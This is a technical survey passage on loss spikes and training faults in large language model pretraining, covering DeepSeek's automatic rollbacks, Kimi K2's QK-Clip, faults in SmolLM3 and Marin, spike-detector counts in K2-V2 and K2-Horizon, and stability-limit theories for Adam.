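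The restart is also a rare case in which engineers know that a model's computation changed during a run, because they changed it themselves. Every attention head began scoring positions differently at the same step, and the loss rose visibly. When training alone creates or replaces a couple of heads, the change is far smaller and happens gradually.

### DeepSeek's automatic rollbacks

The Chinese company DeepSeek trains mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token. In each layer, the router sends a token to 6 of 384 experts, and one additional expert processes every token.

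*Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide, reports that DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, had no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks over 14.8 trillion tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models: Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens, and Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion. They were harder to train than the previous generation, and the team ran into "notable instability challenges". Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint let a run continue, but the loss spikes returned.

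The engineers found that spikes consistently came with outliers, unusually large values, in the expert layers. Routing seemed to make the outliers worse. The report doesn't explain how, but one plausible loop is that a bad update changes the router and the experts together, the router sends tokens to experts that handle them badly, and the resulting large gradients cause another bad update.

DeepSeek's first remedy, Anticipatory Routing, breaks any such loop by making the router lag behind. At step t the model processes the text with its current weights, but it picks the experts using its weights from some steps earlier. A sudden change in the weights then can't immediately alter which experts see which tokens. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is on, so the team uses it only when needed:

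1. A program detects a loss spike.
2. It rolls the run back a short way.
3. Training resumes with Anticipatory Routing on.
4. After a while, the program returns to normal routing.

The other remedy limits the outliers directly. Each expert multiplies pairs of numbers, one of which gates the other. DeepSeek caps the gate at 10 and keeps the other number between −10 and 10, so their product can't go much above 100. Without the limits, two values of 100 would give 10,000.

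DeepSeek's engineers say they don't fully understand why either method works. They don't report how many spikes or rollbacks occurred, though they call the total overhead of Anticipatory Routing negligible. If that means less than 1%, Anticipatory Routing was on for less than a twentieth of training.

The order of events is also unclear. The limits on the experts were in place throughout the training of both models, so the spikes happened either despite those limits or in earlier attempts that the report doesn't describe.

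Because the program rewinds the run as soon as the loss jumps, the accepted trajectory can look smooth however often the detector fires.

### How Kimi K2 clips attention logits

Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike". Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. It is unrelated to LLM360's K2 models.

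The team used Muon, which evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with AdamW, but training can become unstable. Marin's failed attempt is one example. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) shows another, a two-billion-parameter Muon run at Argonne National Laboratory that diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens.

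In Kimi K2's case the worry was attention logits that kept growing. The team's answer, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce them. If x_i is the vector at position i, the head computes a query W_q x_i and a key W_k x_j, and their dot product is the logit (leaving out the constant divisor). At every training step:

1. The program records the largest logit, s_max, that each head produced on the current batch.
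2. The optimizer updates the weights as usual.
3. For each head, the program compares s_max with a fixed limit τ and computes

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\tau}{s_{\max}},\ 1\right)$$

4. It rescales that head's weights:

$$W_q \leftarrow \eta^{\alpha} W_q \qquad W_k \leftarrow \eta^{1-\alpha} W_k$$

The two exponents sum to one, so every logit in the head shrinks by the factor η. Kimi's web page on the model gives this general formula, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) gives the even split, α = ½, which multiplies both matrices by √(τ/s_max).

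If the limit is 100 and a head's largest logit is 400, η is 0.25. The program then halves both matrices, and the same input gives a largest logit of about 100. Heads that stayed under the limit have η = 1 and don't change. Guo (2025) adds that the program rescales only matrices that belong to the one head, since shrinking a shared matrix would disturb the other heads.

Unlike the rearrangements that the OPT and GLM-130B teams used to avoid overflow, QK-Clip changes what the model computes, because it also shrinks the differences between logits. If one position's logit exceeds another's by 8, the head gives it e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much weight. Scaling both logits by 0.25 reduces the difference to 2 and the ratio to about 7. Corrections this large should be rare, because the program checks every head at every step and would scale a logit that has just reached 102 by only 0.98. As training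 went on, the logits fell into a safe range by themselves and the clipping stopped.

QK-Clip responds to attention logits inside the model, so it can act before the loss changes, but its threshold can also trigger clipping when none is needed. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) examines the further training of a finished model in which about 27 attention heads normally have logits above 100. The largest logit stayed within 1% of its original value, so the logits were not exploding. Clipping made the results worse with that paper's own optimizer.

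The lack of reported loss spikes in Kimi K2's training doesn't prove that the model needed QK-Clip. DeepSeek-V3 is similar in size and was trained on nearly as much text before QK-Clip was introduced. Its developers also reported no serious spikes.

### What "no loss spikes" means

The developers' statements are hard to compare once they are side by side:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Spikes disclosed | Rewinding disclosed |
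|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Many short, two major | After both major spikes |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | Many, one without full recovery | Several trials from step 80,000; final phase run twice |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | None irrecoverable | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion | 32 and 33 trillion | Recurring, no count | Automatic, no count |
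| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | None | No statement in the abstract |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | Smooth curve, no count | Restart from scratch after 1 trillion tokens |

The DeepSeek-V3 report says the run had no rollbacks and no "irrecoverable" loss spikes. No spike was therefore discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but the run could have had any number of spikes from which the loss recovered. The claim in the Kimi K2 abstract sounds stronger because it covers spikes of every kind. However, the abstract doesn't define a spike, so the strength of the claim depends on what the team would have counted as one.

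Smoothing a loss curve can hide spikes. If the loss rises by one nat for a single step, a curve averaged over 100 steps rises by only 0.01 nats, too little to see. Guo reproduces a per-step loss curve for Kimi K2, which is much better evidence than a sentence in an abstract because readers can check it by eye for large jumps, though not for a small permanent shift like Marin's.

Developers also disagree about which spikes matter. *Every FLOP Counts* separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect the model, from wide ones, which sometimes reduce benchmark scores to nearly random levels. The developers found it difficult to eliminate spikes completely. A team that ignored narrow spikes could describe the same run as spike-free.

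Readers can check a claim of "no spikes" only if the team publishes its detection rule and applies it to the discarded steps as well as the accepted ones. *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) do both.

### Faults that left the loss looking normal

For the first two days of training SmolLM3, Hugging Face's three-billion-parameter model, the loss fell and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But the team's benchmarks on intermediate checkpoints showed that, at about one trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than its predecessor SmolLM2 had at the same stage. SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mix.

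Hugging Face traced the problem to tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. SmolLM2 fit on one GPU, but each copy of SmolLM3 needed two. The program gave both GPUs the same random seed, so they filled their halves of each matrix with the same random numbers.

If two units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so in exact arithmetic they stay identical throughout training. Rounding differences may eventually make them differ, but until then the layer has far fewer distinct units than intended. That would be consistent with a three-billion-parameter model performing like a much smaller one.

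To test the explanation, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The gap disappeared when each GPU used a different seed. The team restarted SmolLM3 from scratch, discarding a trillion tokens of training.

The fault had therefore raised the loss from the beginning. The engineers couldn't tell, because they had no run of the same model without the fault for comparison. They couldn't use SmolLM2's loss curve either, because SmolLM3 used a different tokenizer and different data, both of which affect the loss per token. A check for duplicated weights would have caught the fault before the first step, whereas a monitor for sudden rises in loss would have missed it at any sensitivity.

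Marin found one of its faults through a benchmark as well. In the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, its model scored about 55% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. That was about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team discovered that a cached data set contained the benchmark's own test questions. Training on the answers should raise a score, but these copies lacked the calculation tags that the standard test includes, and the unfamiliar tags lowered the model's score. After the team removed the contaminated data and made other changes, the score rose to 69%. The test questions were too few to have much effect on an average loss over a trillion tokens.

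Other faults appear in the loss too late for a person to respond, or do not appear in it at all. In short tests of an 80-billion-parameter model at Argonne, runs with three different optimizers failed within the first 14 steps. Foreman notes that the gradient norm became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss was still flat. One step is enough time for a program to reject the update, but not for a person watching a chart to react. In another Argonne run, training stopped after step 37 without an error message, and the last logged loss was normal. After 30 minutes without output, a watchdog program shut the job down, replaced a machine and restarted the job.

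Silent errors from defective chips can also leave the loss looking normal, so a team that checks only the loss is unlikely to notice them. In experiments, weights drifted while the loss stayed normal, but the machines were already known to be faulty, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary production runs.

### Faults in data order that the loss did reveal

SmolLM3 also had a fault that did show in the loss. Before the run with the bad seeds, Hugging Face had replaced the program that feeds text to the model, and the loss curve became noisier. The engineers remembered a similar curve from a shuffling bug years before. The new program was reading the pieces of each document in order, so a single long code file could fill a batch. The engineers shuffled the pieces in advance, which took about an hour, and the curve was smooth when they relaunched.

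Near step 190,000, in the final phase of Marin's run, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, which could easily have passed for instability. The validation loss, measured on text the model didn't train on, hardly moved. If the model had broken, both losses should have changed. Because only the training loss shifted, the likely cause was the training text, even though the team hadn't changed its data mix.

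The suspect was the shuffle. To decide which piece of text came next, Marin used the rule

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where N is the number of pieces and a shares no factor with N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. The rule uses each piece exactly once and needs almost no memory. But if a is very small or very close to N, the program walks through the data nearly in order. Should the files happen to have similar texts next to each other, the model gets long stretches of the same kind of material.

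The team reran the phase from step 160,000 with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each index into halves and scrambles them over several rounds. The shift didn't return. The team had also changed its math data, so the rerun didn't isolate the effect of the shuffle, but the steady validation loss makes shuffling by far the most likely cause of the shift.

Comparing the training loss with the validation loss takes little effort and should work in other runs if the validation text stays the same. Argonne changed the data mix twice while training a two-billion-parameter model on 7.8 trillion tokens, and the training loss dropped at each change. The validation loss dropped too, probably because Argonne also drew its validation text from the new mix. Someone who saw only the curves could take these drops for sudden gains in ability.

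### Who publishes, and what stays private

LLM360, Marin and Hugging Face publish the most detailed records because they treat openness as part of the project, but their models are small by current standards. The records of trillion-parameter training come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release their models' weights but only summarize how the runs went.

These companies also choose what to include. Developers have good reason to describe an instability that their new method fixed, or to advertise a run that went smoothly. They have less reason to describe a run that failed for unknown reasons, and they may publish no report at all if it produced no model. Dividing the number of reported spikes by the number of published runs would therefore give a meaningless rate. The published accounts are more useful for showing that a kind of fault exists and, in a case like Marin's, for testing a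 remedy.

Foreman's slides list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM-176B, but the model's public log records only one. The log didn't prevent the mistake from circulating, but it does let readers check the claim. Nothing comparable is available for the largest closed models.

Most of what circulates about faults in those models is hearsay. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* repeats two stories, both introduced with "apparently". In one, experts in Google's Gemini 2 Pro could skip tokens when they had too many. A later token could push out an earlier one, so the model's treatment of a word could depend on later text.

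The other story is that OpenAI's first attempt at training GPT-4 suffered because the program added up numbers from different GPUs in float16. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighboring float16 numbers are 1 apart, so adding 0.4 to 1,024 a thousand times, with rounding after each addition, gives 1,024 instead of 1,424. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel over many steps, errors that are always in the same direction accumulate. A fault like that could slow learning from the first step without ever making the loss jump.

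## What complete loss logs show: detectors, counts and rollbacks in K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

In two projects after K2-65B, LLM360 counted loss spikes by a fixed rule over the whole of training, including the stretches the team later discarded. *K2-V2*, from December 2025, covers a dense 70-billion-parameter model. *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, covers six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, the largest of which is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters per token. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also published the training logs for both projects, so outsiders can recount the spikes with a different rule.

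### How the detector works

The detector compares the loss at each step with the typical loss in a window of steps. In *K2-V2* the window covers about 1% of the run, or about 12,500 of the 1.25 million planned steps.

The typical loss is the median in the window, m. The typical amount of noise is the median absolute deviation, a, which is the median distance of the losses from m. Scores of this kind have the form

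$$m_t = \mathrm{median}_i(L_i) \qquad a_t = \mathrm{median}_i\,|L_i - m_t| \qquad z_t = \frac{L_t - m_t}{c\,a_t}$$

where i runs over the steps in the window and c is a constant, usually 1 or 1.4826. Both projects set the threshold at z = 5.

Suppose a window of seven steps has losses of 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 3.00. The median is 2.00, and the median distance from it is 0.01. With c = 1, the last step scores 100. A score based on the mean and standard deviation would be only about 2.4, because the spike raises the mean to 2.14 and the standard deviation to 0.35.

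Two teams that both use a threshold of 5 could easily get very different spike counts from the same log if they choose different values of the constant c. For normally distributed noise, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations, so c = 1.4826 converts the score into standard deviations. A threshold of 5 would then give about one false alarm in every three runs of 1.25 million steps, compared with about 470 per run with c = 1. The true figures would be higher because real losses have more extreme values than normal noise.

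Medians also cope better with spikes that last. The batch-skipping rule that Chen and colleagues tested flags a loss more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps. If a fraction p of those steps sits on a high plateau, and the rest of the noise is small, each plateau step is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however high the plateau is. This falls below seven once p exceeds 1/50. After about 20 high steps in the window, the rule would therefore stop flagging them. A median barely moves until the high steps fill nearly half the window, which for K2-V2 means about 6,000 steps.

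Past that point the median fails too, because most of the losses in the window are high. *EnergyCal* (2026), which tests modified versions of the Muon optimizer, uses a similar detector with a window of only 101 steps, so it would stop flagging a plateau after about 50 steps. For this reason the paper also reports the highest loss after warm-up and the final validation loss. Spikes can last long enough to cause this problem in practice. K2-65B's first major spike lasted for nearly a tenth of its run, or about nine times the length of K2-V2's window.

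*K2-V2* likens its detector to the Gradient Spike Score from *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is a gradient's size divided by its average size over the whole run. *SPAM* counts a gradient as spiked if this ratio exceeds a threshold, usually 50. A plain ratio works for gradients because they can grow a thousandfold. It would work poorly for the loss, because a jump from 2 to 3 nats is disastrous for a large model late in training but gives a ratio of only 1.5. Measuring the jump relative to the usual noise in the loss solves this problem.

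The detector flags single steps, but the reports count episodes, which can contain many flagged steps. Counting episodes requires a rule for when one ends. If the loss is high for three steps, normal for two and high for three more, that could be one episode or two, depending on the rule. *EnergyCal* also reports a measure that depends less on this choice. It adds up how far the loss was above the median at every flagged step, so three flagged steps at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3 nats above the median contribute 1.8 nats, whether they belong to one episode or three.

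K2-Horizon also had a live monitor, a separate program that checked the loss during training and helped the team decide when to intervene. The counts in the report come from the z-score detector, so a counted episode didn't necessarily set off an alarm at the time.

Both programs flag only rises in the loss, because a sudden drop gives a negative z, which cannot exceed the threshold of 5. How small a change the detector could register is a question for the checkpoint studies.

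### Counts for the largest model

K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, with an updated data mix in the second. The counts separate episodes on the accepted trajectory from those on erased branches:

| Phase | Accepted episodes | Erased episodes | Total | Share erased | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 184 | 267 | 69% | 29 |
| 2 | 71 | 38 | 109 | 35% | 11 |
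| Both | 154 | 222 | 376 | 59% | 40 |

A published curve of only the accepted trajectory would contain 154 of the 376 episodes, and fewer than a third of the phase 1 episodes. This is the best available measurement of how much a cleaned-up loss curve can leave out.

Of the 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike, so at most about one episode in ten led to a rollback. The team trained through most of the rest. Each rollback erased about six episodes on average in phase 1 and between three and four in phase 2, because the discarded stretch also contained episodes that had not led to the rollback.

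Erased branches should contain more spikes than accepted ones even if the model is equally unstable throughout, because the team discards stretches of training for having spikes. Suppose each attempt at a stretch has a 50% chance of a spike bad enough to make the team rewind. The team retries until an attempt avoids such a spike, so the final curve shows none there, whether it took one attempt or six.

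Erased episodes fell from 184 in phase 1 to 38 in phase 2, but their number depends on how often and how far the team rewound, as well as on the model. Accepted episodes fell only from 83 to 71. These counts don't show that the new data mix in phase 2 made training more stable. A fair comparison would divide the episodes by the number of steps on all branches. Even then, the data mix would not be the only difference, because phase 2 began with a model that had already trained for a long time.

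The published checkpoints are too few to show how the model changed internally during each spike. The team released 68 checkpoints of the 375B model, spread over pretraining and all the later stages of training. Even if all 68 came from pretraining, there would be only 67 intervals between them for 154 accepted episodes, so most spikes can't have an interval to themselves. A change between two checkpoints could have happened during any of the spikes between them, or outside those spikes.

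### When the spikes happened

Most of K2-V2's spikes occurred in the first 40% of the run. K2-Horizon's spikes were more spread out. In its larger models, 43% to 67% fell in the first 40% of training, compared with 91% in the 0.9-billion-parameter model.

The learning rate is an obvious candidate for the difference. K2-V2 and the 0.9B model used cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave:

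$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + (\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi s)}{2}$$

where s is the fraction of the run completed. K2-V2's learning rate fell from 0.00015 to a floor of 0.0000015. All the other K2-Horizon models kept a constant learning rate to the end of pretraining, and the team averaged the last checkpoints together to get the benefit that a decay would normally bring. If a high learning rate causes spikes, a run that never lowers it should go on having them.

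K2-V2's learning rate is still at 66% of its peak when the run is 40% complete. If the chance of a spike at each step were proportional to the learning rate, about 70% of spikes would fall in the first 40% of a run with cosine decay, compared with 40% in a run with a constant rate.

| | Share of spikes in the first 40% of the run |
|---|---|
| Constant learning rate, if risk is proportional to it | 40% |
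| K2-Horizon models with a constant learning rate | 43–67% |
| Cosine decay, if risk is proportional to the learning rate | about 70% |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B, cosine decay | 91% |

Both observed figures are higher than predicted. Something other than the learning rate schedule seems to make early training less stable, and the constant-rate runs give a rough measure of that effect. Combining it with the effect of the cosine decay, by multiplying the odds, gives an expected share of 72% to 88%. That is fairly close to the 91% in the 0.9B model, so the schedule could plausibly account for much of the difference, but not all of it.

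This evidence is limited because only one K2-Horizon model used a decaying learning rate. That model was also the smallest of the six, had a vocabulary about a quarter the size of the others', and trained on 5 trillion tokens rather than 15 or 22 trillion. The shorter run probably doesn't explain the difference. If training became stable after a fixed number of tokens, the longer runs should have had a larger share of their spikes in the first 40% of training, but they had a smaller share. Model size and vocabulary are harder to rule out as explanations.

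K2-V2 adds less support than it seems to, because "most" means more than half, and some of the constant-rate models also had more than half of their spikes in the first 40%.

Experiments on small models suggest that a constant learning rate shouldn't cause late spikes. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters. They cut the warm-up to 16 steps and then held the learning rate constant, at values from about 0.0005 to 0.008. The loss spiked or stalled near the end of the warm-up, with higher spikes at higher learning rates, and training was unstable only at the very beginning.

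Their explanation involves sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, and optimizers that rescale the gradient have a similar limit. Zhou and colleagues found that sharpness was very high after the first update and fell steeply soon afterwards. A learning rate that is too high at step 20 can therefore be safe later.

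This fits the surplus of early spikes in K2-Horizon but not the late spikes. Between a third and 57% of the spikes in the constant-rate models came in the last 60% of the run, long after any such early fall in sharpness. The cause of these late spikes either doesn't occur in a 170-million-parameter model or is so rare that a longer run is needed to see it.

Later in training, sharpness may itself depend on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated the sharpness of published checkpoints by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and the eight-billion-parameter Apertus, the estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell.

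The flat part is what one would expect if the risk of spikes stays about the same throughout a constant-rate run. The rise casts some doubt on the idea that decay protects a run, because stability depends on the learning rate multiplied by the sharpness. If sharpness rises as the learning rate falls, the run might stay just as close to its stability limit. The evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and their measure isn't the curvature itself. In K2-Horizon's 0.9B model, any such rise in sharpness evidently wasn't enough for the spikes to continue.

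Decay can also prevent spikes simply by slowing the model's changes, which leaves fewer chances for training to become unstable. During K2-V2's main run, the team noticed that the training loss and the overall size of the weights stopped changing much once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, and set the learning rate's floor for that reason.

Researchers could settle most of this by training the same model twice on the same batches, once with each schedule, and applying one detector to both logs. K2-Horizon comes close to this comparison because four of its models share a data set and a recipe, but all four used the constant rate.

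### Whether the gradient norm gives a warning

*K2-Horizon* also uses a regression to test whether the gradient norm predicts the odds that a spike is about to begin. In the last ten steps before a spike, each additional standard deviation in the gradient norm multiplied the odds by 1.9 in one estimate and 1.8 in another. Earlier than that, the gradient norm had no measurable predictive value.

An odds ratio of 1.9 is a real effect but makes for a poor alarm. Suppose that a spike normally begins at one step in 10,000. The table shows how the risk changes with the gradient norm:

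| Gradient norm above its average | Chance that a spike is about to begin |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 400 |

Even with a threshold of five standard deviations, a program that rewound the run at every alarm would be wrong about 400 times for every time it was right. A less disruptive response, such as shrinking the update, could still be worthwhile at that rate of false alarms.

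This quantifies the warning sign that the GLM-130B team had described in words, and it suggests that most jumps in the gradient norm are harmless. Huang and colleagues found frequent small bumps in the loss during the first 1,000 steps of training in models with 60 million to one billion parameters. These bumps coincided with gradient spikes, so the spikes could confirm a problem but gave no advance warning of it.

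As with GLM-130B, the order of events doesn't show that large gradients cause spikes, because a few consecutive batches of unusual text could raise the gradient norm first and the loss soon after. The gradient norm of the whole model gave no earlier signal, so if spikes build up slowly in the weights, it is the wrong measure for detecting the build-up. Marin's engineers had more success with the update norm, and the GLM-130B team with the gradient norms of separate layers.

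### A spike that kept coming back

The loss in one K2-Horizon run spiked near step 199,555, and it spiked again when the team repeatedly replayed the same stretch. The team got past the spike only after rolling back further, to step 196,000.

PaLM's engineers got past each spike by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batches around it. In K2-Horizon, however, the repeated failures show that a spike can be close to inevitable from a given checkpoint. At the checkpoints used in the failed replays, the run was apparently already in a state from which the loss would very probably jump.

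The deeper rollback may have helped because replays are seldom exact. If the run resumes from its exact state at step 196,000 and processes the same batches in the same order, exact arithmetic would lead to the same spike. But computers round after every addition, so adding up the gradients from many GPUs in a different order gives a slightly different total.

*R2CC* (2025), a study of how to keep training when network hardware fails, shows how small these differences are. It compared pairs of runs of a 124-million-parameter model that were identical to the last bit until update 402, when a simulated failure changed the order in which one run of each pair added up its gradients. After that, the losses within a pair differed by up to 0.0024 nats per token in either direction. The final perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was at most 0.023% higher in the run with the failure than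 in the run without it.

Differences of that size wouldn't matter to a healthy run, but they might determine whether a fragile one spikes. A replay that starts 3,500 steps before the spike has much more time to drift from the original path than one that starts shortly before it. This would explain the K2-Horizon episode without any change to the data, but it is a guess. If the team also changed the data or the settings when it made the deeper rollback, that could be the explanation instead.

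The episode suggests different causes depending on which of these happened. If the successful replay used the same batches, then those batches weren't enough to cause a spike, and the state of the run mattered. That would agree with PaLM's replay test. It would also mean that the run became fragile between step 196,000 and the start of the failed replays.

Like PaLM's test, the episode can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the optimizer's state, because restoring a checkpoint restores both. To separate them, the team could have restored the weights from just before the spike and cleared the optimizer's running averages. If the loss still jumped, the weights would be the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues took a different approach in their batch-skipping test, where going back one or two optimizer states didn't stop the instability.

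One success is also weak evidence that the depth of the rollback mattered. If each replay had an 80% chance of a spike regardless of where it started, one in five would avoid the spike by chance, and a team that kept trying would eventually get one that did. A second and third replay from step 196,000 would have shown whether the deeper rollback reliably avoided the spike, but a team that has just got its run going again has no reason to run them.

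Chance plays some part in whether a run has spikes. Chen and colleagues trained two 162-million-parameter models with identical settings but different random seeds, and only one had spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* attributes the spikes in Ling's training to "specific interactions between the data and optimizer states". That explanation is compatible with the evidence above but doesn't mention the weights.

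K2-Horizon provides another way to test the role of the data, because it includes two pairs of models in which both members trained on identical batches. The models in a pair should spike at the same steps much more often than by chance if particular batches are enough to cause spikes, but mostly at different steps if the state of the run matters more. The public logs are sufficient for this comparison.

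### Wide spikes and narrow spikes

The K2-V2 team rolled back training after wide spikes, but not after narrow ones, because wide spikes "sometimes hurt downstream task performance", meaning the model's benchmark scores.

The number of training steps that rollbacks discard is a strong argument for this policy. At 1,000 steps per rollback, rolling back for each of the 376 episodes in K2-Horizon's 375B model would have discarded 376,000 steps. A rollback for a narrow spike is worthwhile only if the spike sets the model back by hundreds of steps.

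The team had used a similar rule for K2-65B. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls spikes "benign" if they have little effect on the model and "malignant" if they have a larger effect. The malignant ones could last more than 100 steps, or over 400 million tokens, and the team found them destructive in its evaluations. The Ling developers independently made the same distinction.

Wide spikes almost certainly do harm while they last. A model whose loss has jumped is predicting text badly, and its benchmark scores probably fall too. Rolling back makes it difficult to tell whether the harm persists after the spike. To find out, someone would have to continue training through a wide spike and compare the result with the rolled-back run at the same number of tokens. K2-65B's published spike checkpoints are unusual in allowing part of that comparison.

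*BioMatrix* (2026) checks the effect of narrow spikes more directly. It describes the further training of two existing language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss recovered from every spike within a few steps, without intervention. The team evaluated checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found essentially the same validation loss. This is reassuring, but the models had trained a little between the two checkpoints, so a small amount of progress could have been lost without showing in the comparison. An average over all the held-out data could also miss damage to one narrow ability.

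Huang and colleagues found that even small disturbances can do lasting harm. When they set every spiked gradient entry to zero throughout the training of a 60-million-parameter model, the final model predicted text better than one trained normally.

They suggest that Adam's running averages prolong the damage. In a simulation where ordinary gradients averaged 0.1, they inserted a single gradient of 10. The running average of the gradients took about 50 steps to recover, and the running average of the squared gradients took more than 200. While the average of the squared gradients is too high, Adam's updates to the affected weights are too small.

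The size of this effect depends heavily on Adam's β₂. After 100 steps, a squared gradient keeps 90% of its initial weight in the average with β₂ = 0.999, as in the simulation, but only 0.6% with β₂ = 0.95, which both K2-65B and Ling used. A narrow spike would fade from the average much sooner in those two runs, so the result from the 60-million-parameter model probably overstates the harm to large models trained with the lower β₂.

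## Theories of why the loss spikes

K2-Horizon's repeated replays suggest that a run can enter a state from which a spike is almost certain. Researchers have several theories about what is wrong with that state, most of which start with an update that overshoots.

### The basic stability limit

Take a model with a single weight θ and the loss λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

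$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If λ is 21, each step multiplies θ by −1.1, so the weight crosses the minimum and lands slightly farther from it than before. The loss grows by 21% per step, reaching about 6.7 times its starting value after ten steps. If λ is 19, the factor is −0.9 and the loss falls by almost 90% over ten steps.

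In a model with billions of weights, the condition applies to the sharpness, so one bad direction is enough to make training unstable.

On this simple loss, a run past the limit would diverge, so a spike also needs something that brings the loss back down. One possibility is that the curvature varies with the weights, as in a two-weight example from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, so any two weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly. The curvature there is w₁² + w₂², which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) but only 2 at (1, 1). With η = 0.95, the curvature limit is 2.11. When the weights start at a sharper point, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01. Researchers call this kind of spike a catapult because the overshoot throws the weights into a flatter region.

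### Adam's version of the limit

Adam changes the limit in two ways. When a weight overshoots at every step, its gradient keeps changing sign, and Adam's first running average mostly cancels it out. With β₁ = 0.9, the average of such an alternating gradient is only 1/19 of its size, so Adam tolerates 19 times more curvature. Adam also divides each update by √v, which changes the effective curvature to λ/√v. Ignoring the small constant ε, the one-weight condition becomes

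$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{v}} < \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{\eta(1-\beta_1)} = \frac{38}{\eta}$$

In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained image networks with Adam, computing each update from the entire data set. The sharpness, adjusted for Adam's scaling of each parameter's update, rose to about 38/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. They saw similar effects when training on batches, and the effects were stronger with larger batches.

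It is normal for Adam to run right at its stability limit. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, proved for simple quadratic losses that Adam's second-moment estimate, v, tends to push it there. Below the limit, the gradients shrink, so v decays and the effective steps grow. Above it, the gradients usually grow, so v rises and the steps shrink again. A spike therefore seems to occur only when Adam goes well past the limit before v responds.

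Measuring this in a language model is difficult because a billion weights have 10¹⁸ pairwise curvatures. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, estimated only the largest curvature, starting each estimate from the previous step's result. They tracked this curvature in models with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smallest model trained stably. In the other two, the curvature rose sharply during the warm-up and crossed the limit, and the loss diverged.

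They then tried to lower the curvature by keeping half of the one-billion-parameter model's layers inactive until warm-up ended. The unmodified model diverged on two of three data sets, while the modified one trained stably on all three. This is better evidence than a correlation, though deactivating layers changes more than the curvature. The peak learning rate was 0.008, twenty times their own well-tuned baseline. The experiments show that a model of this size can fail by crossing the limit, but production runs use much gentler settings and may fail for other reasons.

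### The lagging second-moment estimate

Bai and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* how Adam can get well past its limit:

1. While the gradients of some weights are small, v decays by a factor of about β₂ per step, until the effective step η/√v crosses the stability limit.
2. The weights overshoot by more each time, so the gradients grow and the loss jumps.
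3. The large gradients finally raise v, the effective step shrinks, and the loss can recover.

For a weight with λ = 1 and η = 0.0001, the crossing happens when √v falls to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The growing gradients hardly affect v at first, because each new squared gradient is multiplied by only 1 − β₂ in the average.

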